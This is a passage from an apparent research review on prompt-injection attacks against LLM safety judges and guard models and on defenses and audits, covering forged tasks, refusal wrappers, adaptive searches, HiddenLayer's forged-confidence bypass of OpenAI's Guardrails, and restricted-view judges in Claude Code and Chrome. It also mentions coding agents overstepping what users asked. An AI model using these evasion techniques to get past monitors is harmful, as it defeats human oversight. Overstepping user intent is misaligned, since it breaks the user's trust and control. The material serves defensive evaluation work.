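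In one of Kanwat's examples, the original guard scored a harmful request 0.999 by itself and 0.023 with a forged task added. Suppose the forged task alone scores 0.001. The target for the combined text is then max(0.023, 0.999, 0.001) = 0.999, so the guard learns to flag that text as strongly as it flagged the request alone. The score for the whole text matters when the harm is spread across its parts. If two halves of a poison recipe each score 0.2 but score 0.8 together, the target is 0.8.

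Taking the maximum also stops the guard from learning to ignore whatever follows a forged label. Kanwat trained another version to match the original guard's score for the first part only. It resisted ordinary forged tasks nearly as well, with a bypass rate of 2.1%, but it flagged only 0.8% of texts when harmless text came first and harmful text followed in the forged document. Measuring only the bypass rate would miss this failure. The version trained on the maximum flagged all of these texts, and still flagged at least 95.5% when the harmful text was new to it.

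These are Kanwat's main results for Shieldstral. The last column comes from the adaptive search described below, which Kanwat ran only on the original guard and the trained ones.

| Defense | New attacks that got through | Harmless structured text flagged | Texts cleared by adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 5.8% | 50 of 50 |
| Reserved boundary tokens, no training | 76.8% | 6.8% | not tested |
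| Structure detector | 23.2% | 58.6% | not tested |
| Highest score among the pieces, computed at run time | 23.4% | 9.8% | not tested |
| Segment-max training | 0.8–1.6% | 5.0% | 47 of 50 |
| Segment-max training with boundary tokens | 0.9% | 5.8% | 34 of 50 |

A training run took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Training barely changed Shieldstral's performance on ordinary text. AUROC, for example, fell from 0.81 to 0.80, although the sample was too small to rule out a larger loss. Training had a worse side effect on Llama Guard 3. It reduced the model's bypass rate from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the model then flagged 22.5% of harmless texts containing a harmless forged task, up from 2.4%. Kanwat could not explain the increase.

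Another limitation of the target is that it copies the original guard's misses. Without an attack, Shieldstral flagged only about 47% of harmful texts in this test, and the trained version flagged about the same share. Assuming an attack doesn't help the guard catch texts it would otherwise have missed, training lowers the overall miss rate under attack from about 88% to 54%.

Kanwat also tried training on the correct labels instead of the original guard's scores. The resulting guard flagged about 84% of harmful texts and let through only about 1% of attacks on those texts, so its overall miss rate under attack was about 17%. But it flagged 13–15% of ordinary harmless texts, up from about 6%, and caught only about 8% of texts in which the harm came after the forged labels. Kanwat prefers segment-max training because it keeps the original guard's behavior and doesn't create this gap in detecting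 later harm. A developer who mostly faces ordinary harmful requests might reasonably prefer correct labels, or combine them with examples of harm in the last part, a combination Kanwat didn't test.

### What adaptive search found

The results on new attacks are limited because nearly all the attacks in training, and all those in the main test, put the forged task after the harmful request. Kanwat therefore ran tests in which the attacker knew the defense and could move the forged task.

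The first test applied all 654 forms of attack in Kanwat's catalog to each of 50 harmful texts. Four of the texts (8%) got past each trained guard. This was well below the 20% limit Kanwat had set in advance for the guard with boundary tokens, so that defense would have passed if testing had stopped there.

Kanwat then added a search that uses the guard's score after each attempt to choose the next one. With at most 300 attempts per text, it got 47 of the 50 past the trained guard. In 34 of those 47 cases, the successful attack put the forged task before the request, an order found in only 162 of the 10,000 attacked training examples. The search got 34 texts past the guard trained with boundary tokens. This is the only test in which the tokens clearly helped, though Kanwat trained just one guard with them.

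A gradient search was even stronger. It got the guard without boundary tokens to clear all 20 texts Kanwat tried it on. Kanwat never ran the search against the guard with boundary tokens, so 34 of 50 is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve against that guard.

Some of these successes may not have depended on forged tasks. To find out how many, Kanwat repeated the 300-attempt search using only harmless text, with no labels and no forged question. This search cleared 26 of the 50 texts, all among the 47 that the full search had cleared. For those 26, well-chosen harmless words were enough to sway the guard, so the attacker didn't need to make it grade a decoy. Only the search with forged structure cleared the other 21.

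In the control, the first harmless text the search tried, before it had received any scores, got 28% of requests past the original guard but only 6% past the trained one. Training made the guard much harder to sway with arbitrary text, but an attacker who can choose the best of several hundred texts still succeeds about half the time. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, at least one of 300 attempts would almost always succeed, so some requests must be much harder to get past the guard than others.

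These searches require the guard's scores, but an attacker can get them from a downloaded copy of Shieldstral or the trained version that Kanwat released. The trained guard remained vulnerable to attacks unlike those in its training, as did Omni-Judge after Unit 42 retrained it.

### Asking again under a false premise

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged but ask it a second question and compare the verdicts. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, designed this defense for judges that mark answers to factual questions. The judge compares a submitted answer first with the true answer and then with a false one, such as "Penguin" in place of the name of a band. An honest answer should pass the first time and fail the second. An answer that passes both times is suspicious because the verdict doesn't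 seem to depend on the truth.

One test used 600 questions to measure a defense that adds an extra check, which requires a second run of the judge. Each attack submitted a reworded version of the question as the answer. GPT-4o accepted 575 of these attacks with the ordinary prompt but only 2 with the extra check. The number of correct answers it accepted also fell, from 587 to 568. Weaker judges did worse with the check, as Mistral-7B still accepted 265 of the attacks and Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 121 of 600 correct answers.

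The wording of the prompts may explain much of GPT-4o's result. The ordinary prompt told the judge to accept any input that "aligns with the question", and a reworded question arguably does. The second prompt told it to output the same code for an input that matched the question "even if rephrased or paraphrased", which directed the judge to look for this particular attack. A simple check for repeated questions might have worked as well. Liu and colleagues didn't test the method on other attacks or on attackers who knew about it.

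The idea doesn't transfer easily to safety screening because there is no true answer to replace. The nearest equivalent would be to ask the judge again under a false policy that forbids every text. A judge obeying an injected order to answer "safe" would clear the text both times, which would expose the attack. But a judge that is grading a decoy may still be following the policy. It would then clear the decoy under the real policy and flag it under the false one, as it would an honest text, so the check would miss the attack. A judge swayed by a misleading refusal could also pass the check this way.

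### Reading scores instead of words

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, describe a method made for safety verdicts that screens the user's request before the generator responds. The judge grades the request from 0 to 100. The software reads the probability of each possible grade, discards the least likely ones, and averages the rest, weighted by probability, instead of using the grade the judge would write.

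The judge does this twice, once grading how malicious the request is and once how harmless. With m for the first average and b for the second, the final score is

s = ½m + ½(100 − b)

A request that averages 80 for malice and 30 for harmlessness scores 75, and the software blocks it because the score is above 50.

Across six kinds of jailbreak against Llama 3 8B, SelfGrader let through an average of 2.5% of requests, compared with 39% for WildGuard and 70% for Llama Guard. SelfGrader took 0.77 seconds and blocked 1.9% of harmless requests, a rate that rose to 29% without its second grade, which rates harmlessness.

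Most of the improvement seems to come from the graded examples in the prompt, which show the judge what each part of the scale means. Without them, 70% of jailbreaks got through, about the same as with Llama Guard. Reducing the scale from 101 numbers to 2 raised the share that got through to only 11%.

Zhang and colleagues tested some attacks aimed at guards. When they used a random search to find suffixes that would make the guard allow a request, no attempts passed SelfGrader and 47% passed Llama Guard. When they inserted emojis into words, 2% passed SelfGrader and 90% passed Llama Guard. In a test of prompt injections, 5% passed SelfGrader and all passed Llama Guard, but these injections appear to come from a benchmark of attacks on models that process documents, so they probably weren't written to mislead a judge.

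Reading probabilities prevents errors in parsing the judge's wording. But it doesn't separate the request from the instructions, so if a forged task made the judge grade a decoy, both grades could be wrong. A decoy that averaged 5 for malice and 95 for harmlessness would give a final score of 5. Shieldstral already returns a similar score, and forged tasks changed it easily. By default, SelfGrader also uses the generator's model as the judge, the arrangement that Brown and colleagues attacked.

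Scores can still help show which verdicts need review. Li and colleagues tested Jev against the attack that adds a request for a general explanation for a safety course. It weakened Jev's decision on 19 of the 79 harmful requests that Jev had flagged, and 7 of those 19 passed. Jev's confidence was low in all 7 cases, so a rule that sends uncertain verdicts to a person would have caught them. The researchers had designed the attack to get requests past Jev while its confidence stayed high, so it failed in that respect. The rule wouldn't catch every attack, though, because Shieldstral's median score of 0.016 under a forged task would look like a confident "safe".

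### Limiting what the judge reads

Withholding text from a judge keeps that text from swaying it directly. This defense does little for a judge that screens responses, because the judge has to read the response. It is more useful when the judge decides whether an agent may take an action, because the danger is then in the action, and the judge may not need to see the web page or file that prompted it.

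Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a judge. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In auto mode, a chat-model judge decides whether riskier actions may go ahead without the user's approval. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. The software removes the agent's explanations and the results of earlier commands, where hostile text is most likely to appear. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the judge never receives the file, but it can still block the command because the user didn't ask for it.

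The judge doesn't see command results, so it can't check where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a list or invented it. Anthropic accepted this loss in return for protection from injection. When its developers added the agent's explanations and the command results, the judge became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The judge missed the fewest dangerous actions when they removed the user's messages as well as the explanations and results, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

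Even with a restricted view, the judge still has difficult decisions to make. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The judge also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The misses were ordinary errors rather than the result of injections. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

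Text influenced by an attacker can still reach the judge, because a hijacked agent chooses the commands that the judge reads. It can also reach the judge when one agent gives a task to another. The first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks as though the user had authorized it. Anthropic therefore has the judge check the task before the first agent hands it over. A separate detector scans command results for injections and warns the agent about them.

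By August 2026, Anthropic had restored some of the missing context by giving the judge facts such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company made these changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, attacked the system with synthetic cases. The judge's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The added facts describe the state of the system, so the judge gains context without reading web pages or the agent's arguments.

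Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without auto mode's protection. The test therefore reveals little about the judge, because the agents themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. The testers had also optimized the attacks against an older Claude model rather than the judge.

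Google gives its judge in Chrome a narrower view. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the User Alignment Critic, a model that checks each action the browser's agent proposes and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. Parker concedes that it has "less context" but argues that approving or rejecting an action is simpler than planning one. If the critic rejects an action, the agent gets feedback and can try another plan. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes the same design as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

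Parker writes that the critic cannot be "poisoned directly from the web", but web content could still influence it indirectly, because the agent that proposes the action reads web pages. A hijacked agent might propose an action whose metadata looks consistent with the user's goal, such as buying the wrong item from the right shop. Whether the critic could catch this depends on how detailed the metadata is. Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how often the critic stops an attack or blocks a legitimate action.

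## Audits of judges against human labels

Suppose a judge flags a response, an attacker alters it, and the judge then clears it. The alteration may have fooled the judge, or it may have removed the harm, in which case the new verdict is right. The judge's verdicts are the same in both cases, so the changed verdict counts as an error only if someone separately confirms that the response is still harmful.

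Research on jailbreaks has the same problem, because researchers usually use a judge to count how many attempts produced harmful output. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge's verdict from the criterion it stands in for, such as an expert's decision on whether a response breaks a stated policy. Published attack success rates are averages of the verdicts, but people use them to draw conclusions about the criterion.

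### The same responses, scored by four judges

HarmBench is a public collection of harmful requests, and its makers built a set of responses to validate their own classifier. Gao ran that classifier and three small open chat models on 596 responses from the set. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. Gao then added four short wrappers to the harmful responses that each judge had caught. The wrappers were a refusal, friendly small talk, an educational purpose and a fictional frame.

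| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of responses flagged | Flipped by at least one wrapper | Flipped by the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 57% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 100% | 88% |

Gao's counts imply that about 270 of the responses, or 45%, were harmful. Scoring them with the classifier would give a harmful share of 53%, and scoring them with Qwen2.5-3B would give 3%. The classifier missed about 7 harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 52 harmless ones. Qwen2.5-3B caught 16 of the 270 harmful responses.

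The comparison favors the classifier, since the responses come from the set built to validate it. Gao didn't tune the prompt for the chat models, so their low recall may partly reflect the prompt's wording. All four judges also ran in compressed form to fit on a free graphics card. The compressed classifier matched 98.7% of the original's verdicts, but Gao reports no such check for the chat models.

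Gao also searched a fixed library of wrappers, guided by the classifier's score, and flipped 1 of 15 verdicts (6.7%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. A gradient search using the classifier's weights found suffixes that flipped 21 of 30 confident verdicts (70%, with an interval of 54–86%). The other nine responses still scored at least 0.93 when the search ended, but Gao had given it a small budget and expects that a larger one would flip more.

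Two annotators then checked 80 flipped responses. They disagreed on five, but a second review confirmed that all 80 still contained the harmful content. In two of the five, the refusal at the start had misled an annotator, as it had misled the judges.

The classifier's robustness to wrappers may come from its bias toward "harmful", which shows in its false alarms, rather than from its classification training. The chat models lean heavily toward "safe". A wrapper therefore has to shift the classifier's score a long way to change a verdict, but may need to shift Qwen2.5-3B's score only slightly. Gao recorded every judge's probabilities, so one could test this by lowering the chat models' thresholds until their recall matched the classifier's and then adding the wrappers again. Even the classifier missed most harmful responses when Eiras and colleagues followed them with a very long refusal.

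### Why the effect of a refusal differs so much between studies

In Gao's study, a refusal placed before harmful text flipped 39–88% of the chat models' correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues found a rate of 19.9% on GPT-4o-mini and at most 3.5% on three other chat models.

Much of the gap comes from how many harmful responses each flip rate covers, which was 291 of 300 for GPT-4o-mini but 16 of about 270 for Qwen2.5-3B. The refusal hid 19% of all harmful responses from GPT-4o-mini, 25% from Phi-3.5-mini, 14% from Qwen2.5-7B and 5% from Qwen2.5-3B, which puts GPT-4o-mini in the middle of the range. This share is the better measure of how much extra harm gets through, although the flip rate better reflects how fragile a judge's correct verdicts are.

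Among these four judges, those with lower recall also have higher flip rates, ranging from 20% for GPT-4o-mini to 88% for Qwen2.5-3B. This may be because the judges with low recall were close to passing the few responses they flagged.

The two studies also differed in their judge prompts and wrappers. Gao's prompt asked only whether the response complied by providing harmful content, without the warning about refusals that Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini. Gao's wrapper was only a refusal, while Zhou and colleagues followed the refusal with a hypothetical frame.

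Even with the same judge, prompt and wrapper, the flip rate depends on which model wrote the responses. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the refusal flipped 39% of correct verdicts on responses from Vicuna-13B, 26% on those from Llama 2 7B, and 8% on those from each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A different mix of responses could therefore have made the overall rate much higher or lower than 19.9%.

### Near-chance accuracy on a filtered sample

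Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They gave four open models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, either directly or using one of four jailbreak methods. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. By this standard, 1,437 responses (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were harmless. The paper mistakenly swaps these two percentages.

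To test four specialized judges, the researchers balanced the data so that half of the remaining 2,746 responses were harmful. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was only a little better, reported as 57% in one place in the paper and 53% in another. The HarmBench classifier, which was 90% accurate in Gao's study, was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. On Llama's responses, the AUROC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

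Schwinn and colleagues blame differences between these responses and the ones that developers use to validate judges. Jailbreaks can produce garbled text, for example, and each model has its own style. How the researchers chose the responses is probably just as important. To save labor, they had people label only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged.

Testing a judge only on responses that a filtering judge flagged can lower its measured accuracy. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the filtering judge flags 90 of these and 90 harmless ones. It is right about 900 of the 1,000 responses, but only half of the 180 it flagged. Any other judge that gives the same verdicts would also score 50% on those 180. An accuracy near 50% on such a sample means that a judge can hardly tell StrongREJECT's false alarms from its correct flags. The judge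 could still be right about most responses in ordinary use, where many are plain refusals.

The filter also removed every harmful response that StrongREJECT had missed, so the audit can't be used to estimate what share of all harmful responses the four judges miss. That share is the figure that matters most for a screening system. The researchers used the filter to avoid spending their labelling budget on obvious refusals, which make up most of the responses that a judge clears. One jailbreak method, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request.

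The evidence on false alarms is stronger, since only 22% of the flagged responses that people checked were harmful. False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 1,000 attempts, even if the model never produces anything harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful once the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. Even a perfect judge wouldn't make such comparisons entirely fair. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing mismatched success rates to comparing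 two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

The judges also shared many errors. One judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% on responses that the other three all got wrong. On some requests the four judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels, so a vote would not have solved the problem.

Some disagreement comes from responses that are hard for anyone to classify. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses, a sample chosen to include many on which automatic judges disagreed. They put 108 in an ambiguous or partly compliant category. On the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (about 78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (about 77%). Both did well above chance on this difficult sample, but not well enough to replace human labels.

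### Measuring content without people

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, the source of the previous section's comparison of eight defenses, Li and colleagues used software to check whether an attack had changed the content. Their test framework, RobustJudge, contains no safety task, but Schwinn and colleagues cite it as evidence that attacks can make judges call every harmful output safe.

Some of the framework's attacks rewrite the response, so a higher score may be deserved. For each response, RobustJudge therefore computes

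g = 0.1(s′ − s) − (e′ − e)

where s and s′ are the judge's scores out of 10 before and after the attack, and e and e′ are an automatic measure of quality between 0 and 1. If the score rises from 4 to 7 and the measured quality rises by 0.1, then g = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any value above zero counts as a success.

Under this rule, an attack succeeds even if the judge's score stays the same, as long as the added text lowers the measured quality, because g is then positive. The quality measures are also imperfect. For code, the measure agreed with people about the direction of change in 90% of cases of severe damage, but in only 77% of cases where the attack had left the main code intact and people saw no change in how well it worked. A high success rate can therefore come with a small effect. GPT-5's success rate was 83%, but its average g was only 0.12, or just over one point out of ten.

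In a separate test, judges had to choose between a good answer and a bad one that carried the attack. The failure rate here includes cases in which the judge would have chosen the bad answer anyway. The results for one attack, in which the added text pretends that the judge has already finished its task, show how much the prompt matters:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Arena-Hard prompt | Google Vertex prompt |
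|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 13% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 39% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 96% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0% | 73% |

The Arena-Hard prompt was the best of the three for OpenChat and Llama and the worst for Qwen and Mistral, so an audit has to test the judge and the prompt as a pair.

Li and colleagues also rank the defenses by a single number, the average of the attack success rate that remains and the ordinary performance lost. Asking another model to detect attacks had the best (lowest) score, 30.3%. Without any defense, about 59.7% of attacks succeeded and no performance was lost, which gives 29.9%, so by this measure none of the eight defenses was better than doing nothing. This is mostly a reason to distrust the measure, since a missed attack and a false alarm rarely do equal harm.

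### Correcting a reported rate

We can sometimes calculate the true rate of harmful responses from the rate a judge reports if we know how often the judge errs. If 400 of 1,000 responses are harmful, a judge with the HarmBench classifier's precision and recall catches 97.4% of the 400, or about 390. These make up 83.5% of the responses it flags, so it flags about 467 and reports a rate of 47%. A hypothetical judge with 30% recall and 90% precision catches 120, flags about 133 and reports 13%.

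We can express the share of responses that are both harmful and flagged in two ways, as the reported rate times precision or as the true rate times recall. Setting them equal gives

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

This is 0.467 × 0.835 / 0.974 = 0.40 for the classifier and 0.133 × 0.90 / 0.30 = 0.40 for the other judge.

Gao recommends multiplying a judge's rate by its precision alone before reporting it, and Schwinn and colleagues correct their rates the same way. This gives 39% for the classifier, which works because the classifier's recall is close to 1. For the other judge it gives 12%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 13%. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. Gao acknowledges that this method won't correct the chat models' rates. Schwinn and colleagues couldn't have divided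 by recall, because they had no labels for the responses that StrongREJECT cleared.

The formula with both terms becomes inaccurate when the share of harmful responses changes, because precision depends on that share. In the example, the judge wrongly flags 77 of 600 harmless responses, or 12.8%. If the next batch of 1,000 contains only 100 harmful responses and the judge makes errors at the same rates, it flags 97 of the harmful responses and 115 of the 900 harmless ones, for a reported rate of 21%. With the old precision of 0.835, the formula estimates the true rate at 18%, when it is 10%.

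Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this by using a correction from medical testing. It relies on recall R and the false positive rate f, neither of which depends on how common harm is. If t is the true rate and r the reported one, then r = tR + (1 − t)f, and so

t = (r − f) / (R − f)

For the new batch, this is (0.213 − 0.128) / (0.974 − 0.128) = 0.10, as it should be.

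The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the denominator, which shrinks as a judge gets closer to guessing. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate changes the estimate by 1.2 points for the classifier and by 3.6 points for the hypothetical judge, whose false positive rate is about 2%. Uncertainty about recall can affect the estimate even more. Gao's estimate of Qwen2.5-3B's recall is based on 16 responses, so the true recall could be between about 4% and 9%. If that judge reported a rate of 3% with its usual precision, the true rate could be between about 29% and 73%.

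*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check transaction agents, argues that the true rate of harmful responses can't be inferred from a reported rate of zero if the judge's recall is unknown. Even if a judge is known to have 20% recall and flags none of 100 responses, up to about 15% of responses could still be harmful.

Correcting a rate also requires human labels, which could instead be used to estimate the rate directly from a sample of the new responses. Lee and colleagues worked out when it is better to use the labels to measure the judge's errors. Their condition implies that a judge equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses must be right more than about 85% of the time, even in the most favorable case, where half of the responses are harmful. None of the seven judges they tested on human comparisons of chatbot answers was accurate enough.

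The main problem for judges under attack is the assumption that R and f stay the same, because an attack lowers R. Suppose every harmful response in the original batch of 1,000 carries a suffix that flips 70% of the classifier's correct verdicts, as Gao's gradient search did in its small test. Recall falls from 0.974 to 0.29, and the judge labels 19% of the batch harmful. Correcting this figure with the error rates measured before the attack gives an estimate of 8%, but the true rate is still 40%.

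A judge's error rates can vary with the content even without an attack, so *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the texts for human labelling from the same sample that the rate describes. People should label some of the cleared texts as well as the flagged ones. For the judge that flagged 133 of 1,000 responses, labelling 100 of the flagged ones would turn up about 90 harmful responses, and labelling 100 of the 867 cleared ones about 32. Scaling up gives 133 × 0.90 + 867 × 0.32, or about 400 harmful responses. This estimate doesn't assume that the judge behaves as it did on other data, but measuring harm among cleared texts takes many more labels when that harm is very rare.

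### Designing a robustness test

A robustness test starts with harmful and harmless texts that people have labelled. Flip and bypass rates cover only the texts that the judge got right at first, so the results should also include the judge's ordinary miss rate, as Kanwat's do.

The judge then evaluates each text without the added words, with them, and with filler of similar length as a control. If the added words had no effect, any changes in the verdict would be equally likely in either direction. Suppose 12 harmful texts go from flagged to cleared and 4 go the other way. An imbalance at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so it is only weak evidence of an effect. Reporting only the 12 newly cleared texts would make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

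When a judge's verdicts vary between runs, selecting texts by their original verdict makes every random change look like a successful attack. If a judge flags a borderline text on 80% of runs, and the experimenter keeps it because the judge flagged it once, the next run will clear it 20% of the time with nothing added. Rerunning the judge on the unaltered texts shows how many verdicts change through noise alone, and rerunning it on the altered texts shows whether the changes last.

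Confidence intervals have to reflect the number of separate texts. Ten wrappers on 100 responses give 1,000 verdicts, but the verdicts aren't independent, because a response that is easy to disguise with one wrapper is often easy to disguise with the others. Kanwat handled this by repeatedly redrawing the texts at random, then the versions of the attack within each text, and measuring how much the bypass rate varied.

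Human checks are more convincing when the annotators don't know what the judge decided. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two models built on the same pretrained model are vulnerable to more of the same jailbreaks than two models from separate pretraining runs. Using WildGuard's verdicts, the correlation in vulnerability was 0.203 higher for models with the same base. Two of the researchers then labelled 1,200 responses without seeing WildGuard's verdicts, the model's name or each other's labels. With their labels, the difference fell to 0.156, so it remained, but WildGuard's verdicts had probably overstated it. The two labellers agreed only moderately on what counted as a refusal, with a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

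A fixed list of attacks gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can do. Gao's classifier would have looked nearly immune if the study had stopped at wrappers. A test should therefore include a search that responds to the judge's scores or verdicts, with a stated budget. If the attack is meant to be reusable, the test should measure the result on texts that the search didn't use. Writing down the predictions and success criteria beforehand, as Kanwat did for the main experiments, makes it harder to present the luckiest of many attempts as typical.

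An audit should also make the same additions to harmless texts, because a judge that flags everything has a bypass rate of zero. It helps to include some that resemble attacks, such as a lesson on prompt injection or a support ticket that quotes a refusal. A judge with a low bypass rate may still serve ordinary users badly if it flags these texts only because of how they look.

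## Reports from released products and real submissions

Unlike experiments, reports from actual use don't let researchers choose the judge, the attack or the text. They can still show that people try to influence judges and that a particular release failed at least once. They usually can't show how often attacks succeed or how much harm follows, because a successful attack on a safety judge looks like any other "safe" verdict in the records. The counts available so far come from hiring and peer review, where judges assess merit rather than safety and hidden text stays in the document for researchers to find.

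### HiddenLayer's test of OpenAI's Guardrails

On October 6, 2025, OpenAI released Guardrails, a toolkit of checks that developers can put around a chatbot or an agent. Four days later, McCauley and Schulz (2025) reported in *Same Model, Different Hat* that they had bypassed two of the toolkit's judges. Both researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products.

The first judge looks for jailbreaks, meaning manipulation such as role-play or disguised text. It doesn't check for harm itself, so by design it lets through a plain request for bomb instructions. OpenAI leaves those requests to a separate moderation check. McCauley and Schulz used the recommended settings, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a confidence threshold of 0.7.

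They sent a jailbreak that asked for instructions related to a biological weapon. The judge gave 95% confidence that it was a jailbreak, and the software blocked it. They then added a forged verdict in the style of the judge's report, with a lower confidence and a false threshold. The judge returned a confidence of 0.675, the figure in the forgery, and the software let the message through. The same message then got the generator to produce the harmful instructions.

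As a check, McCauley and Schulz lowered the real threshold to 0.6, and the software blocked the same message. This suggests that the judge still classified the message as a jailbreak, but with lower confidence. The software compares that confidence score with the threshold the developer sets, so the message had originally passed because the trick lowered the score. McCauley and Schulz describe the trick as lying to the judge about the threshold, which the judge doesn't control.

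The second judge checks an agent's tool calls and their results for hostile instructions. Here the attacker wrote a web page that told the agent to send a secret value to an outside address, although the user had only asked for a summary. The judge flagged it with 95% confidence, but let it through when the page included a similar forgery.

McCauley and Schulz tested one prompt and one web page. They don't report how many attempts they made, how often the attack succeeded, or any control with filler of the same length. HiddenLayer also benefits commercially from doubts about built-in protections, as Unit 42's parent company does from the claims about AdvJudge-Zero. The test shows that the default configuration failed on these inputs, but it gives much weaker support to their general claim that a judge must inherit its model's weakness to injection.

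### Why a stated confidence is easy to influence

The Guardrails judge writes its confidence as part of its answer, generating the digits as it does any other text, by predicting what comes next. If the screened text contains a number in the right format next to the word "confidence", the judge is likely to repeat that number.

The attacker also only needs to get the score below the threshold, and can do this without reversing the verdict. A judge that lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.675 can still label the message a jailbreak, and a forgery that gives the same label may conflict less with the rest of the text than one that labels the message safe. A threshold of 0.6 would have stopped this message, but an attacker who knows or guesses the new threshold can suggest a lower score.

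Shieldstral doesn't write its score as text, so an attacker can't supply a number for it to copy, but forged tasks still lowered the score. A developer could also ignore the stated confidence and block whatever the judge labels a jailbreak. That would probably have stopped HiddenLayer's message but caused more false alarms, and an attacker could then try to change the label.

A judge's stated confidence is also a rough measure when nobody is attacking the judge. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the documentation for this check, reports a benchmark of 4,000 conversations, half of them jailbreaks. When OpenAI limited false alarms to 1% of harmless conversations, GPT-4.1 mini caught no jailbreaks, while the larger GPT-4.1 caught all of them. GPT-4.1 mini probably gave its highest confidence to more than 1% of the harmless conversations, so no threshold could catch jailbreaks and stay within the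 limit. The smaller model was faster, with a median time of 1.5 seconds compared with 3.0.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply to HiddenLayer. *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025), a news article from Malwarebytes, another security company, was published three days after HiddenLayer's post and included no comment from OpenAI.

In January 2026, OpenAI's documentation still used GPT-4.1 mini and a threshold of 0.7 as the example configuration, with the judge generating its own confidence score. OpenAI built the benchmark from three collections of jailbreaks and a set of synthetic harmless conversations, and describes none of them as containing text aimed at the judge. A near-perfect score on the benchmark, like GPT-4.1's, is therefore little evidence that a judge can resist forged verdicts.

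The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* recommends the same threshold and adds that smaller models may need a higher one because their confidence estimates are noisier. That advice makes sense for reducing false alarms, but a higher threshold is also easier to evade. With a threshold of 0.9, an attacker could avoid being flagged by forging a confidence of 0.85.

These settings don't show whether HiddenLayer's attack still works, because OpenAI could have rewritten the judge's prompt, which is in the toolkit's public code, without changing them. As of March 2026, OpenAI still labelled the Python version a preview.

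### Developers' own warnings

OpenAI had warned of this kind of failure almost two years earlier in *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023), a guide for developers. The company wrote that a language model used as a guardrail has the same vulnerabilities as the model it protects, and that one injection could evade both. It suggested adding fixed rules or older kinds of classifier. HiddenLayer reached much the same conclusion, so the two companies disagree less about the danger than the headlines suggested.

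The makers of guard models have published less. Kanwat quotes the Llama Guard paper's warning that the model "may be susceptible to prompt injection attacks" and also cites gpt-oss-safeguard's score of 0.512 on OpenAI's forbidden-phrase test. Developers can't convert that score into a bypass rate for a judge, because a model might refuse the phrase every time and still grade a decoy. Neither company describes what such an attack on a guard would look like or how to build one that resists it. Kanwat also found no injection test in the Shieldstral paper.

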